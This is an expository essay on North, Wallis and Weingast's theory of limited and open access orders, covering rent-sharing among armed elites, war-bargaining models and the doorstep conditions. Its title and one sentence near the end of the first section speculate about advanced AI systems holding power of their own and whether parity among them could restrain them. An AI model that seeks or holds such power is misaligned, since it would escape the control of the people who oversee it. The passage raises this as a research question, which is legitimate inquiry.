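# Limited and open access orders: elite bargains, impersonal rules, and whether they could hold among AI systems

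## What are limited access and open access orders?

A limited access order is a society that keeps order by reserving valuable activities, and the right to form organisations, for a coalition of powerful people. An open access order is a society in which any citizen may form organisations and compete in politics and the economy under the same rules. North, Wallis and Weingast use the terms in *Violence and Social Orders* (2009) to explain how societies contain violence. They argue that almost every large society in recorded history has been a limited access order, and that open access orders first appeared about two hundred years ago and still include only a small part of humanity.

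### The problem of violence

Every society has members who could seriously harm others, and the ones who matter most can get other people to fight alongside them. The state can't fully explain why they refrain from violence, because police forces and courts are themselves groups of powerful people whose cooperation needs explaining. North and colleagues therefore start by imagining two armed leaders who live near each other in a region with no effective government. The leaders could agree to disarm, but the first to do so might be killed, and no third party would punish the other for breaking the agreement. So both stay armed, and any peace between them has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each keeps it because he is better off that way.

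Small bands of twenty-five to fifty people hold together more easily because everyone knows who has a temper and expects to deal with the same people next month. Personal acquaintance cannot hold together a society of thousands, and the theory is about what takes its place.

The theory calls the armed leaders *violence specialists*, meaning people or groups able to organise force on a large scale, such as warlords or, in a minor way, the heads of street gangs. It holds that income they would lose by fighting can keep two of them at peace. It calls this income *rent*, which means income from an asset or privilege above what its holder could earn in the next best use. Someone who would do a job for $10 an hour but no less, and who gets $15, earns a rent of $5 an hour. Rents often exist because somebody keeps competitors out. For example, when a city issues few taxi licences, the drivers who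 hold one can charge more.

Few violence specialists can run a port or a temple, so they share their privileges with people who can. The *dominant coalition* is everyone who shares power and rents and jointly keeps order, and its members are the *elites*. In a provincial town, for example, the police chief, the bishop, the largest landowner and the owner of the only bus company might all depend on one another's goodwill. All four would be elites, but a rich shopkeeper whom they could easily ruin would not.

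### Institutions, organisations and impersonal rules

*Institutions* are a society's written and unwritten rules, together with people's beliefs about how others will behave. A driver learns from a speed limit how fast to go and how fast to expect others to go. *Organisations* are particular groups of people who coordinate their actions to pursue partly shared goals. In football, the offside rule is an institution and a club is an organisation.

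North and colleagues call an organisation adherent if it lasts only as long as every member wants to take part, as with a weekly card game among friends. A contractual organisation, such as a company, can do more because its partners can make commitments that a court will enforce even if those commitments no longer suit them next year. The dominant coalition resembles the card players because it has no court above it, but it can act as the court for everybody else and choose whose agreements to enforce. Where judges uphold only the contracts of the coalition's members, only those members can build a bank or a trading house of any size. "Limited access" refers chiefly to this restriction.

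An *impersonal rule* applies equally to everyone in a stated class, regardless of who they are or whom they know. Under an impersonal rule for driving licences, anyone who is old enough and passes the test gets one. North and colleagues think that limited access orders cannot apply even this rule impersonally, and they cite research by Bertrand, Djankov, Hanna and Mullainathan on corruption in India.

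Wallis (2011), in *Institutions, organizations, impersonality, and interests*, keeps "impersonal" for treating everyone the same. Economists had often used the word for any dealing between strangers, but strangers can deal with each other without treating everyone the same. Wallis and North (2010), in *Defining the State*, give the example of Genoese merchants who traded in Hamburg with people they had never met. They could do so because each side knew which organisation the other belonged to, so a merchant's treatment still depended on his organisation. Wallis (2011) calls such dealings "anonymous". He adds that an impersonal rule need not cover the whole population. A law that treats all nobles alike is impersonal among nobles, even if it treats peasants badly.

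People show whether they live by such rules when the rules go against their own side, and Wallis compares two elections to illustrate this. In 2000 the US Supreme Court ruled for George W. Bush in a disputed presidential race, and Al Gore and the Democrats accepted the ruling although they lost a great deal by it. In Kenya, hundreds of people died in violence after officials declared the incumbent, Mwai Kibaki, the winner of the close election of December 2007. The settlement changed the rules to fit one person, creating a new post of prime minister for the losing candidate, Raila Odinga.

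### Three social orders

North and colleagues sort human history into three social orders. The foraging order consists of small hunter-gatherer bands, and no permanent group of more than several hundred people existed until about ten thousand years ago. The limited access order arose between five and ten thousand years ago, with the first large settled societies. They also call it the natural state, because for most of the time since then almost no other kind of large society has kept order. The open access order emerged in a few countries at the beginning of the nineteenth century. When their book came out, North and colleagues estimated that perhaps 25 of the world's roughly 200 countries, with 15 percent of its people, lived under open access.

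Limited access orders vary widely. The book's examples include Mesopotamia in the third millennium BCE, Britain under the Tudors and Russia under Putin. *Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) adds Idi Amin's Uganda, the Soviet Union and Mexico. In all of them, what people may do depends heavily on who they are and whom they know. They are not closed, since even a slave in Rome could rise into the elite. North and his colleagues do not regard them as broken versions of modern democracies. Many hold elections, but elections work differently where a government can discipline voters by taking away a district's services if it votes the wrong way.

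Rents exist under open access too. An inventor with a new product earns them, and politicians try to create them for their supporters. But anyone may set up a rival firm or party to compete for them, so rents tend to shrink. According to the theory, a society moves from limited to open access in about fifty years, once it has met certain "doorstep conditions" such as the rule of law among elites.

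According to the book's figures, countries with incomes above $20,000 a head had about 64 trade and business associations per million people, while the poorest had fewer than three. Between 1950 and 2004, the rich countries, excluding the oil states, grew in 84 percent of years and the poorer ones in 66 percent. The poorer countries grew faster in the years when they did grow, at 5.35 percent compared with 3.88 percent, but they lost those gains because their economies shrank more often and more sharply. North and colleagues take this as a sign that open access orders cope better with shocks. The evidence is suggestive, but the tables use income as a proxy for access, and other differences between rich and poor countries could produce the same pattern.

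### The double balance

The theory links politics and economics through the *double balance*, the claim that political and economic access tend to open or close together, and that neither can change for long without the other. North, Wallis and Weingast (2006), in *A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History*, argue for this by considering both kinds of imbalance. Suppose a ruling group keeps politics to itself but lets anyone start a business. It will use its control over who may enter a market to reward its friends, and competition will shrink. Suppose instead that politics is open but a few families own the banks and the ports. Those families have the means to undermine their political rivals.

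Under open access, economic and political competition support each other. New firms and industries keep appearing, a process the economist Joseph Schumpeter called creative destruction, so politicians cannot decide who gets rich and who owes them favours. Independent associations, even garden clubs and soccer leagues, can become political when a government threatens their rights. Opposition parties have good reason to expose a government that gives its friends control of markets.

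In the 2009 book, North and colleagues also use the phrase in a more military sense, to mean that the division of economic benefits matches the division of fighting capacity and political power. A general who grows stronger is likely to demand a larger share, and if the others misjudge his strength and refuse, war may follow.

The claim fits most rich countries in 2000. Excluding oil states and countries too small for the democracy index leaves twenty-one of the thirty richest, and nineteen of those had the top score. France fell just short, while Singapore, the seventh richest country, ranked 109th. Singapore's exception is compatible with the double balance as a tendency, but it counts against reading it as a law.

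If rents keep the peace, a reform that abolishes monopolies in a limited access order may remove armed factions' reason not to fight. North and colleagues offer this as one explanation of why development advice often fails. In their account, advisers urge countries to copy the markets and elections of open access orders, even though those countries' stability depends on rents.

### Weber's monopoly and Olson's bandit

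Most theories of the state start with a single authority that already controls force. The German sociologist Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, defined the state as the community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. North and colleagues accept this as a description of open access orders. In limited access orders, they say, the capacity for violence stays dispersed among members of the coalition, and a theorist who begins with a monopoly has assumed away the hardest part of the problem. They criticize Weber's followers more than Weber, who was defining the state of his own day. He remarks, in a passage that Wallis and North quote, that in the past all sorts of institutions used force as a matter of course.

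The American economist Mancur Olson did try to explain where the monopoly comes from. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) started from the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but whom most people there still preferred to the bandits he suppressed. Roving bandits take what they can and move on, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by taking a regular share as tax, which leaves his victims a reason to work. He will even pay for public goods. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he gains by spending on them until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income, because he gets one of those three dollars back.

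Olson's bandit is a single decision-maker, an assumption that North and colleagues reject. North had made it himself in 1981, when he modelled the state as a revenue-maximising monarch. Wallis and North object that one person cannot coerce a group, because everyone has to sleep. A king needs soldiers, and at least some of them must have a reason other than fear to follow him. Olson would probably not have denied this, since his bandit leads a band, but his model does not explain why the band obeys. Olson treats rents as the ruler's takings, while North and colleagues argue that rents also stop other powerful people from turning on the ruler and on each other. In their account, the state is therefore a coalition that has to keep its own members content.

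### From working paper to book

The theory first appeared in the working paper of December 2006. In it, North and colleagues used the term "primitive" for what the book calls the foraging order. They dated open access to the last three hundred years and counted about two dozen open societies. The 2007 paper, written with Steven Webb of the World Bank, applied the idea to developing countries. A short version, North, Wallis and Weingast's *Violence and the Rise of Open-Access Orders*, appeared in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2009, and the book followed the same year.

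North shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics and was a leading figure in new institutional economics, the school that explains economic performance through a society's rules and organisations. In *Access Orders and the 'New' New Institutional Economics of Development*, Gray treats the theory as the latest reformulation of that school's ideas, whereas North and his associates present it as a radical break.

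The book describes itself as a conceptual framework, uses history to illustrate that framework but not to test it, and acknowledges that it contains no finished theory of the state. Wallis and North sketched such a theory a year later, defining the state as the organisation that organises other organisations and the government as only its public part. Wallis (2015), in *Rules, Organizations, and Governments*, moves the emphasis further from force. He argues that the essential feature of government is its ability to coordinate people, whereas most social scientists would say it is the ability to coerce them.

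One open question is whether the move to rules for all depends on *elite parity*, a distribution of power in which no elite member or faction can safely override the others. In the 2006 paper, North and colleagues write that the balance of force among violence specialists need not be perfect, but they concede in a footnote that a specialist who could be sure of never meeting another rival would do better to conquer than to share. Another open question is whether anything like elite parity would exist among advanced AI systems if they came to hold power of their own. Wallis and North point out that everyone has to sleep, but software can run around the clock and in many copies.

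## How does dividing rents keep armed elites from fighting?

Neither of the two armed leaders can safely disarm first. In North and colleagues' solution, they divide their region, and each recognises the other's right to the land, labour and trade in his half. People produce more in peace, so each leader earns more from his half than he would during a war. This extra income is his rent from peace. Each leader knows that fighting would destroy the other's rent as well as his own, so each has reason to believe the other's promise not to attack.

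Each leader still needs weapons to deter the other, keep his own clients obedient, and keep newcomers out. The two also have to adjust their agreement as circumstances change. A third armed leader would compete for the same tribute and trade, and the rents might shrink until they no longer outweighed the temptation to fight. North and colleagues therefore treat keeping others out as part of keeping the peace. Once the border holds, a leader gains by making his half richer, for example by giving one merchant the sole right to trade across it. The merchant then has a strong interest in keeping that leader in power.

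The two leaders could also admit a newcomer. A larger coalition is harder to overthrow, but each member gets a smaller share. A member's threat to leave also protects him less, because the coalition loses less if he goes. North and colleagues conclude that a coalition can grow too large to be stable. But new members do not always take much from the old ones. Leon's *Feudalism, Collaboration and Path Dependence in England's Political Development* (2018) models England after the Norman Conquest, where a large elite rebelled often and kings recruited commoners to help defeat the rebels. The kings rewarded these commoners by making them members of the elite. They gave up little by doing so, because one lord's enjoyment of the rents only partly reduced what was left for the king.

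### How much each side must receive

A leader will keep the peace if his share is worth at least what he could expect from a war. Hall (2025), in *History in the Shadow of Violence*, a lecture on the theory, gives the condition in essentially this form:

share ≥ (chance of winning × spoils) − cost of fighting

The cost includes the military expense and also the business that a war would interrupt, including any business with the enemy.

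Suppose the whole region yields 100 a year in peace. A war would leave only 60, which the winner would take, and fighting would cost each side 10. If the eastern leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 × 60 − 10 = 32 to him and 0.3 × 60 − 10 = 8 to the western leader. These minimums add up to 40, which leaves many ways to divide the 100 that would satisfy both. If the eastern leader's chance is 95 percent, he needs at least 47. The western leader would then expect to lose 7 by fighting, so he would be better off in peace even if he received nothing.

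So peace does not require the two leaders to be equally strong. An even split would satisfy the eastern leader whatever his chance of winning, because even a war he was certain to win would be worth exactly 50 to him. But the share the western leader can insist on does depend on their relative strength. Once the eastern leader's chance of winning passes five in six, the western leader does better to accept nothing than to fight. He may still receive an income, but he can no longer secure it by threatening war.

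The calculation also depends on how much a war destroys, because rents help keep the peace only if fighting would put them at risk. A mine or an oil field may come through undamaged, which makes it a prize for the winner as well as a source of income in peace. If war left the full 100, the two minimums at a 70 percent chance would be 60 and 20, leaving much less to bargain over. Besley and Persson (2011), in *The Logic of Political Violence*, count resource rents and foreign aid among the main determinants of whether a country has peace, repression or civil war.

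### How strength becomes a chance of winning

Economists often describe the link between strength and victory with a contest function:

p = a^m / (a^m + b^m)

Here a and b are the two sides' strengths, p is the first side's chance of winning, and m measures how decisive an advantage is. A leader with twice his rival's strength wins two times in three if m is 1, four times in five if m is 2, and about 94 times in a hundred if m is 4. In the example above, the weaker leader could insist on a share if m is 1, a tiny share if m is 2, and nothing if m is 4.

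How much a two-to-one advantage matters therefore depends on the technology of war. Castles probably made an advantage less decisive, since a small garrison behind walls could hold off a larger army. In *Castles*, Desierto and Koyama (2026) describe a medieval order built on a coalition of a king and barons with their own soldiers and wealth. They call the castle a baron's most important resource and dispute the conventional view that private castles were a sign of a weak state.

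### When victory is permanent

The example so far concerns one year's income. North and colleagues think the balance of force "need not be perfect" because even a leader who wins everything is often worse off than if he had not fought. They concede that this reasoning fails for a winner who "could be sure that no rival would emerge", but they think another specialist always arises in practice.

Suppose that war again leaves 60 in the first year, but the winner then rules alone and collects the full 100 every year after that. Suppose also that both leaders value money due next year at 90 percent of money today, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 10 now. The prize is worth 60 for the first year plus 900 for all the later ones, or 960. At a 70 percent chance of winning, war is worth 0.7 × 960 − 10 = 662 to the eastern leader, so he will keep the peace only if he gets at least 66.2 a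 year.

| Chance of winning | Smallest acceptable share if war decides one year's income | Smallest acceptable yearly share if victory is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32 | 66.2 |
| 30% | 8 | 27.8 |
| 95% | 47 | 90.2 |
| 5% | 0 | 3.8 |

The weaker leader's minimum also rises, because he too might win the whole region for good. With permanent victory, the two minimums add up to 94 at either set of odds. Peace is still possible, but only 6 of the 100 is left to bargain over, and an even split no longer satisfies the stronger leader. Peace therefore requires rents roughly in proportion to each party's capacity for violence, which Hall calls the proportionality principle.

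Misjudgements also become more dangerous. If each leader believes he has a 55 percent chance of winning, each will demand nearly 52 of the 100, so no division can satisfy both. When only one year's income was at stake, the same mistake would have done no harm, since each would have settled for 23.

Suppose instead that after a year a new rival, as strong as the old one, takes the loser's place and the winner goes back to his former share. With a 70 percent chance of winning, the eastern leader would accept about 9 a year to keep the peace, because victory would bring him only one year of sole control, while defeat would end his income permanently. The prospect of new rivals is therefore much of what restrains the stronger side.

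### Why shifting power breaks bargains

In each of these examples, some peaceful division is better for both leaders than war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that this holds quite generally when war is costly, and asked why wars still happen. One of his answers is that the parties may be unable to commit to a division, because nobody can force them to honour it later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that this inability becomes a cause of war when power shifts quickly and by a large amount.

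Suppose that the eastern leader has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but the western leader has just found silver and will soon hire a much larger army, which will give him a 95 percent chance from next year. Victory is permanent, as before, so an immediate attack is worth 662 to the eastern leader. If he waits, the western leader will be able to insist on about 90 of every 100. Even if the western leader gave him the whole 100 this year, the eastern leader's income from now on would be worth at most about 188, so he attacks now.

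Both leaders would prefer a treaty that gave the eastern leader 67 a year forever. It would be worth 670 to him, and the remaining 33 a year would be worth 330 to the western leader, who can expect only 278 from a war this year. But a war next year would be worth 902 to the western leader, so he would break the treaty. The eastern leader knows this and does not sign. If the shift were slower, and the western leader's chance of winning were going to rise by only one percentage point, he could prevent a war by giving the eastern leader about 75 this year instead of 66.

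Powell finds the same mechanism in wars that seem to start for different reasons. In some, striking first brings a large advantage. In others, the two sides fight over something that would make its owner stronger in later disputes, such as the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that in the first case, a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent, which amounts to a large and rapid shift in power. This is also why neither violence specialist will disarm first. Disarming would cause such a shift, and the other specialist could not credibly promise not to exploit it.

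In principle, a coalition can survive a shift in power by giving more to whoever has grown stronger. Hall gives several reasons why this is slow and difficult. Members do not know exactly how strong the others are, privileges are often tied to particular people and cannot be transferred, and a group without an organisation has nobody to bargain for it. Elites have also tried to secure peace by exchanging hostages, often children, or by marrying into each other's families, which gives each side more to lose by attacking. These ties are hard to rearrange when power changes, and they do not last. Hall quotes the Renaissance scholar Erasmus, who warned that a peace made by marriage breaks when one of the couple dies.

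In *The Violence Trap*, Cox, North and Weingast (2019) argue that bargaining after such shocks often fails in limited access orders. They report that the median regime in the developing world has a violent change of leadership once every eight years. Their figures for 697 regimes since 1840, reproduced by Hall, show that the median regime lasted seven years in countries with below-median incomes and sixty in the richest tenth. The comparison fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of failed bargains, since rich and poor countries differ in many other ways.

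### Joining the coalition or staying a warlord

North and colleagues assume that a violence specialist would rather be inside the coalition than outside. Van Bavel, Ansink and van Besouw (2016), in *Understanding the economics of limited access orders*, question this with a formal model in which specialists choose whether to join. Those who join agree on a tax and collect it from the producers they control. They keep the tax below 100 percent because people work less when they expect to lose what they make. Those who stay outside are warlords, who have no secure hold on any producers and so take everything they can. Specialists move to whichever occupation pays better, until both pay the same.

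The coalition's share of production follows a version of the contest function:

share = θe^m / (θe^m + w^m)

*The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) models a coalition of e members and a group of w warlords, where θ is the fighting advantage that members gain from cooperating. The coalition's best tax rate is 1 − α, where α is the percentage by which output rises when producers work 1 percent harder. The ratio of members to warlords, e/w, settles at ((1 − α)θ)^(1/(1 − m)).

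If α is 0.6, θ is 2 and m is 0.5, values van Bavel and colleagues use in their illustrations, the tax rate is 40 percent and 39 of every 100 specialists join the coalition. Those 39 control about 62 percent of production, and the other 61 live as warlords. If α is 0.2 instead, the coalition taxes at 80 percent and 72 specialists join.

These figures show why the coalition is less stable than North and colleagues suppose. When output responds strongly to effort, members do best to tax lightly. But warlords also gain from the extra output, because they take all of it wherever they are in control, so more specialists leave the coalition. Producers therefore lose much of their output either to heavy taxes under a strong coalition or to the many warlords who emerge when taxes are light. Van Besouw and colleagues regard warlords as a permanent feature of most limited access orders and point to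 parts of sub-Saharan Africa as the clearest example.

Better cooperation within the coalition can bring in more specialists without raising the tax. If θ rose to 3 in the first case, 59 specialists would join at the same 40 percent tax. Producers can also form organisations such as guilds and town communities, which van Bavel and colleagues trace back to the eleventh century in western Europe. In the model, these organisations keep part of the output out of reach of both the coalition and the warlords. People then produce more, and up to a point even the specialists gain, because they take a smaller share of a larger total.

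All the specialists in the model are equally strong, so it cannot show what happens when one of them dominates. It also differs from the original story in the number of people involved. If there are only two leaders, each knows that his own attack would start the war and destroy the rents. In a coalition of a hundred, a member who leaves changes total output very little and can go on profiting from the order that the others maintain. This seems a real weakness in any argument that moves directly from two specialists to a large coalition. North and colleagues would presumably answer that coalitions build organisations to hold their members together, and some have done this much better than others.

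### Fragile, basic and mature orders

North and colleagues distinguish three types of limited access order by the organisations each can support, though they stress that the types differ in degree. In a *fragile* order, the state can barely hold itself together and supports no other organisation. The peace depends on particular leaders, and a bad harvest or a change in prices may upset it. Examples in their 2009 book included Haiti, Iraq, Afghanistan and Somalia.

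Law in a fragile order is simple. The Salic law of the early medieval Franks was largely a list of payments, such as 15 solidi (gold coins) for cutting off a man's middle finger and 600 for killing a count. The payments deterred violence and gave families a way to end a feud without further killing.

A *basic* order has a durable state with settled rules about matters such as who succeeds a dead ruler, how much tribute people owe and how to divide the spoils of conquest. Without such rules, elites could test one another's strength again each time one of these matters arose. Other organisations can exist, but only if they are closely tied to the state. A medieval bishop, for example, headed a religious organisation and held a formal place in government.

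In a *mature* order, elites can run organisations outside the state's immediate control, and courts uphold their agreements. These organisations also make the state's promises more believable, because they give elites some means of punishing a ruler who breaks his word. Van Besouw and colleagues think their model may fit fragile and basic orders better than mature ones.

Societies can move in either direction. North and colleagues describe Nazi Germany as a mature order that became a basic one when the regime brought independent organisations under its control. They also give the example of Rome, where the Senate chose two consuls for a one-year term after the Romans expelled their last king, and both stepped down when it ended. Consuls commanded armies outside the city, and the arrangement worked as long as the senators could act together against a consul who exceeded his powers.

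As Rome expanded, its commanders became too strong for the Senate to restrain. Sulla led his army into the city in 88 BCE and Julius Caesar did the same in 49 BCE, each claiming to defend Roman rights against tyranny. The civil wars ended with Augustus as emperor. He and his successors kept many of the Republic's formal institutions, but these no longer worked as they had when the Senate could discipline a consul.

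## What are the doorstep conditions, and why would elites accept them?

North and colleagues argue that a limited access order can make relations among its elites more secure, and move close to open access, by meeting three *doorstep conditions*: the rule of law for elites, perpetually lived organisations, and consolidated political control of the military. The Roman Republic lost the third condition, and broke down, when the Senate could no longer punish a commander who turned his army on the city. Together, the three conditions allow members of the dominant coalition to deal with one another under impersonal rules. They don't directly help anyone outside the coalition, and extending the rules to other people is a separate step.

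The explanation cannot depend on elites being generous or farsighted. Nobody in seventeenth-century Europe could have planned an open access order, because none had ever existed. North and colleagues therefore require that each change suit the coalition that made it and be able to survive in the society of its time, even if its later effects would have surprised everyone involved.

### Rule of law for elites

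Members of a dominant coalition quarrel over land, inheritance and office, and a quarrel between two of them can draw in their allies. Every limited access order therefore has people who arbitrate, and in some places arbitration grows into a system of courts. Rule of law for elites exists when those courts apply the law without bias to everyone of a given rank. The law itself may be very unfair, for example by letting only nobles own land.

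Elites want predictable rules, but some elites are much stronger than others, and a law that ignores this will soon go unenforced. One solution is to write the differences into the law, as the Franks did when they set a higher payment for killing a lord than for killing a slave. Judges can then apply the law as written without offending the powerful people they depend on.

English land law moved slowly towards a single rule for all elite owners. In his coronation oath of 1100, Henry I promised that a tenant's heirs could inherit his land by paying a just fee. For centuries, powerful lords still had an advantage in enforcing their claims, so an owner's security depended on who he was. Judges and lawmakers gradually reduced the many kinds of elite landholding to one, and North and colleagues date the rule of law for elite land from the Tenures Abolition Act of 1660.

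Landowners gained from this in two ways. An estate could go to whoever would use it best, since it no longer tended to end up with whoever had the most political power, and a buyer didn't need to worry about the seller's connections. Owners also had a shared reason to defend their rights, because a king who violates a right that all lords hold sets a precedent against every one of them, whereas the others may not care if he takes away one lord's special privilege.

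This explains why landowners as a group would want equal treatment. It is less convincing for the strongest lords, who had to give up an advantage in court. The dispute over parity is partly about whether they would do so without rivals of similar strength.

### Perpetually lived organisations

A perpetually lived organisation is one whose existence does not depend on the life of any particular member, though it need not last forever. It can make promises that still bind it after its present members have died or left. A corporation can do this because the law treats it as a person with its own property and debts, but a partnership cannot because the partners must form it again whenever one of them dies or withdraws.

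North and colleagues conclude that Roman institutions were durable without being perpetually lived. Many institutions around the emperor lasted for centuries, but an agreement with one emperor could not be enforced against the next. Each emperor was above the law, so he could not bind his successor. Emperors often left wills that divided their property and named the next emperor, but their successors routinely ignored these wills and sometimes killed the named heir. Lenders to medieval kings had a similar problem, since a new king often felt no obligation to pay his predecessor's debts.

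The difficulty persisted in the early United States, where the money in a state treasurer's accounts legally belonged to the treasurer. As North and colleagues put it, the treasury died whenever the treasurer did. When a treasurer died or left office, auditors had to go through the old accounts, which often failed to balance, and the state could spend years in court trying to recover the difference.

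A company can outlive its founders only if courts keep upholding its property and contracts. If each new ruler can cancel what the last one granted, the company's charter is secure only until the next change of ruler. North and colleagues therefore argue that a state cannot guarantee a company's perpetual existence unless the state's own commitments outlast its rulers.

Suppose a trading company earns 1 a year for its owners, who again value money due next year at 90 percent of money today. If the charter is safe forever, the company is worth 10. If there is a one in ten chance each year that a new ruler will cancel the charter, the company is worth about 5.3, and the charter has about a 12 percent chance of lasting twenty years. In the figures Hall reproduces, three quarters of regimes in countries with below-median incomes lasted seventeen years or less. A new regime may leave old charters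 in place, but an investor cannot count on it.

To solve this problem, Europeans had to separate the king from his office. Medieval lawyers developed the idea that a king had two bodies, a natural body and a corporate body that outlived it. The lands of the Crown belonged to the corporate body, so the living king could not give them away without consent. But whoever gave that consent had to last as well. In 1414, the Council of Constance claimed authority over the pope, and general councils were supposed to meet every five years, but popes had stopped calling them by the middle of the century. North and colleagues infer that a state becomes perpetually lived only when it contains at least two lasting organisations, each able to hold the other to its commitments. England had this after 1688, when royal debt became a debt of Parliament that no king could alter alone.

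Elites had selfish reasons to want perpetual organisations. The Russia Company, chartered in 1553, had a monopoly of English trade with Russia and belonged to powerful friends of the government. Such a charter protected a rent by keeping competitors out. If the company was also permanent, its owners could pass the rent to their heirs or sell their shares, and the government could ask for money in return.

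These organisations depend on the rule of law for elites, because a corporation can't reliably enforce its rights if judges always side with powerful lords. Copying the legal form of a corporation does not solve this. In many fragile and basic orders, a chartered company still survives only as long as the government approves of it.

### Consolidated political control of the military

North and colleagues called this condition "political control of the military" in 2006, and their 2009 book listed it as "consolidated control of the military". Consolidation means that one organisation commands all the country's armed forces. Political control means that this organisation answers to civilian authorities. The book describes the Soviet Union as a rare limited access order with consolidated control, so consolidation alone is not enough to bring a society close to open access. In both versions,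 the full definition also requires credible conventions about when force may be used against members of the coalition.

The book gives practical tests for political control of the military. Civilian leaders must be able to take and hold office without the active support of the armed forces. Serving officers must not sit as legislators or ministers. The military must not own major economic assets that it can buy or sell without civilian consent, and civilians must choose the high command. By these standards, North and colleagues think many countries, perhaps most, lack such control even today. A country may have a civilian government and a professional army and still fail if everyone knows the army might step in.

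Factions normally refuse to let any one faction hold all the weapons, for the same reason that neither of the two armed leaders would disarm first. That faction could take everything, so the others arm themselves too, and force stays dispersed across the coalition.

Sometimes one faction seizes all the arms anyway. North and colleagues expect this to produce a tyranny, because nothing stops the armed faction from breaking its promises. They also expect its control to be brief, because the other factions have no reason to trust it and good reason to seek weapons of their own. The Soviet Union lasted almost seventy years, so brief control is at best a tendency.

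North and colleagues argue that unarmed elites need two safeguards to restrain an army that has no rival. First, the coalition must agree on what counts as a legitimate use of force, so that its members recognise a breach and react together. North and colleagues call this a constitutional agreement, although it need not be written. Second, non-military organisations must be strong enough to punish the government and the army for a breach, for example by withholding money.

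The second safeguard requires organisations, not just rich individuals. For example, suppose twenty merchants each pay a commander 1 a year in tax. If he values future money as the company's owners did, each merchant's future payments are worth 10 to him. He can seize 15 from one merchant by surprise, after which the others will hide their savings. If only the victim stops paying, the commander gains 5 from the robbery. If the merchants have an assembly that can stop all twenty from paying, he loses future payments worth 200 to get 15. The threat to stop paying works only while he needs their taxes, which is one reason it matters whether an army owns mines or factories.

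To control the military, an assembly can decide whether to fight and how much to spend, and leave commanders to decide how to fight. The assembly must be hard to bribe or dissolve, and the organisations behind it need property that a court will protect. Political control of the military therefore depends on the other two conditions, and North and colleagues consider it the hardest to achieve. If elites can trust the safeguards, they benefit from fewer civil wars and no longer need private armies or armed patrons.

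### How the British navy learned to pay its bills

The book's main example is the British navy, for which North and colleagues rely largely on the naval historian N. A. M. Rodger. In the fourteenth century, the king owned fewer than one in ten of the navy's ships, and towns and cities provided ships and officers. The Tudors began to centralise the fleet, but control of the shipyards, armouries and food supply remained dispersed.

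The system depended on personal credit. In 1665, the government owed Denis Gauden, who was in charge of the navy's food, almost £426,000. Gauden bought provisions on credit that he arranged himself, then waited for the government to repay him. After the war, officials found no better option than to renew his contract and add partners in case he died. New suppliers had little reason to compete to supply the navy, because whoever had the best connections would be paid first and might be the only one to stay in business.

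The results were poor. When war with France began in 1689, the fleet was so badly prepared that the House of Commons sent the whole Victualling Board, which bought the navy's food, to the Tower of London. In 1693 the navy failed to protect a convoy, and the French captured ninety-two merchant ships, which they sold for 30 million livres, more than France had spent on its entire navy the year before.

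The navy then began to pay its contractors with navy bills, which were promises to pay that the government redeemed in the order it issued them. A supplier who didn't want to wait could sell the bill to an investor at a discount. He no longer needed a friend at the Victualling Board, so the navy could invite several large firms to compete for its contracts. If the navy paid late, investors would offer less for its next bills, which would make borrowing more expensive.

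Better food let the fleet stay at sea longer. Around 1700, no navy could keep a large fleet at sea for much more than a month before bad provisions made the crews ill. During the Seven Years' War, Admiral Hawke's ships stayed off the French coast for six months. They trapped the French fleet in Quiberon Bay, and France could not supply its troops in Canada.

The navy bills show how private investors can punish a military organisation without using force. They are weaker evidence about perpetually lived organisations, because North and colleagues acknowledge not knowing who the suppliers were or whether they were formal corporations. A navy is also less able than an army to occupy the capital, so we can learn little about what prevents a coup from its good relations with creditors.

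### From personal to impersonal exchange

In most limited access orders, a rich merchant needs a patron with soldiers in case of civil war. A long contract with a merchant who has a different patron is therefore risky, because a war would put the two merchants on opposite sides. Fair courts and lasting companies remove some of the contract's risk, but not the risk from war. Once a single accountable organisation controls the armed forces, the merchant can give up his patron and trade with members of other factions.

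People can deal with an organisation regardless of who runs it. North and colleagues give the example of the Bank of England, which customers could trust without knowing any of the bankers, because its obligations did not depend on who they were. More people could safely trade with each other, so societies on the doorstep tended to grow richer.

Wallis and North later corrected part of this account, because the book had not properly distinguished anonymous dealings between strangers from impersonal rules. In the revised version, the doorstep conditions give elites an opportunity to make anonymous dealings impersonal, so that the same rules apply to members of every organisation.

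Wallis and North use the basketball player Kobe Bryant to explain why someone might support common rules even when they go against his own side. In the 2008–09 season, the Los Angeles Lakers paid Bryant about $21 million. If he would have played for $1 million, his rent from the sport was about $20 million. But other teams would have paid him roughly $20 million, so only about $1 million of his rent depended on the Lakers. The rest depended on the league, whose success rested partly on the public's belief that referees were fair. Bryant therefore had a financial reason to care about the league's rules as well as his team's success.

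A merchant who could prosper under any of several patrons would have a similar interest in fair courts. Wallis and North admit that this cannot fully explain the rise of impersonal rules, because each person would like others to carry the burden of upholding them. A player may also want to win badly enough to cheat.

### Causes or a description?

North and colleagues say that the doorstep conditions are necessary but not sufficient for the transition to open access. They write that classical Athens, the Roman Republic and the city-states of northern Italy "appear to have been on the doorstep", although none of them became an open access order. But in the same chapter they call Britain, France, the Dutch Republic and the United States the first societies to reach the doorstep, and say that the Romans never solved the problem of perpetual life.

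The inconsistency matters because either answer raises a problem. If the older societies met the conditions, something else must explain why the transition happened when it did. If they did not, the first four societies to meet the conditions all moved to open access soon afterwards, and it is hard to tell the conditions from the early stages of the transition. Each condition is also a matter of degree, and the book sets no threshold, so a historian who already knows that Britain became an open access order may be too ready to find that it had reached the doorstep by 1800.

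The order of the conditions is uncertain too. In 2006, North and colleagues wrote that each condition required those before it. Three years later, they said only that the first societies to make the transition had met them in that order. They cite research by Haber and colleagues on modern Mexico, which has corporations with legally perpetual lives but still lacks secure rule of law even for elites. Mexican banks face the threat of nationalisation, and courts do not enforce property rights in land clearly enough to support mortgage lending.

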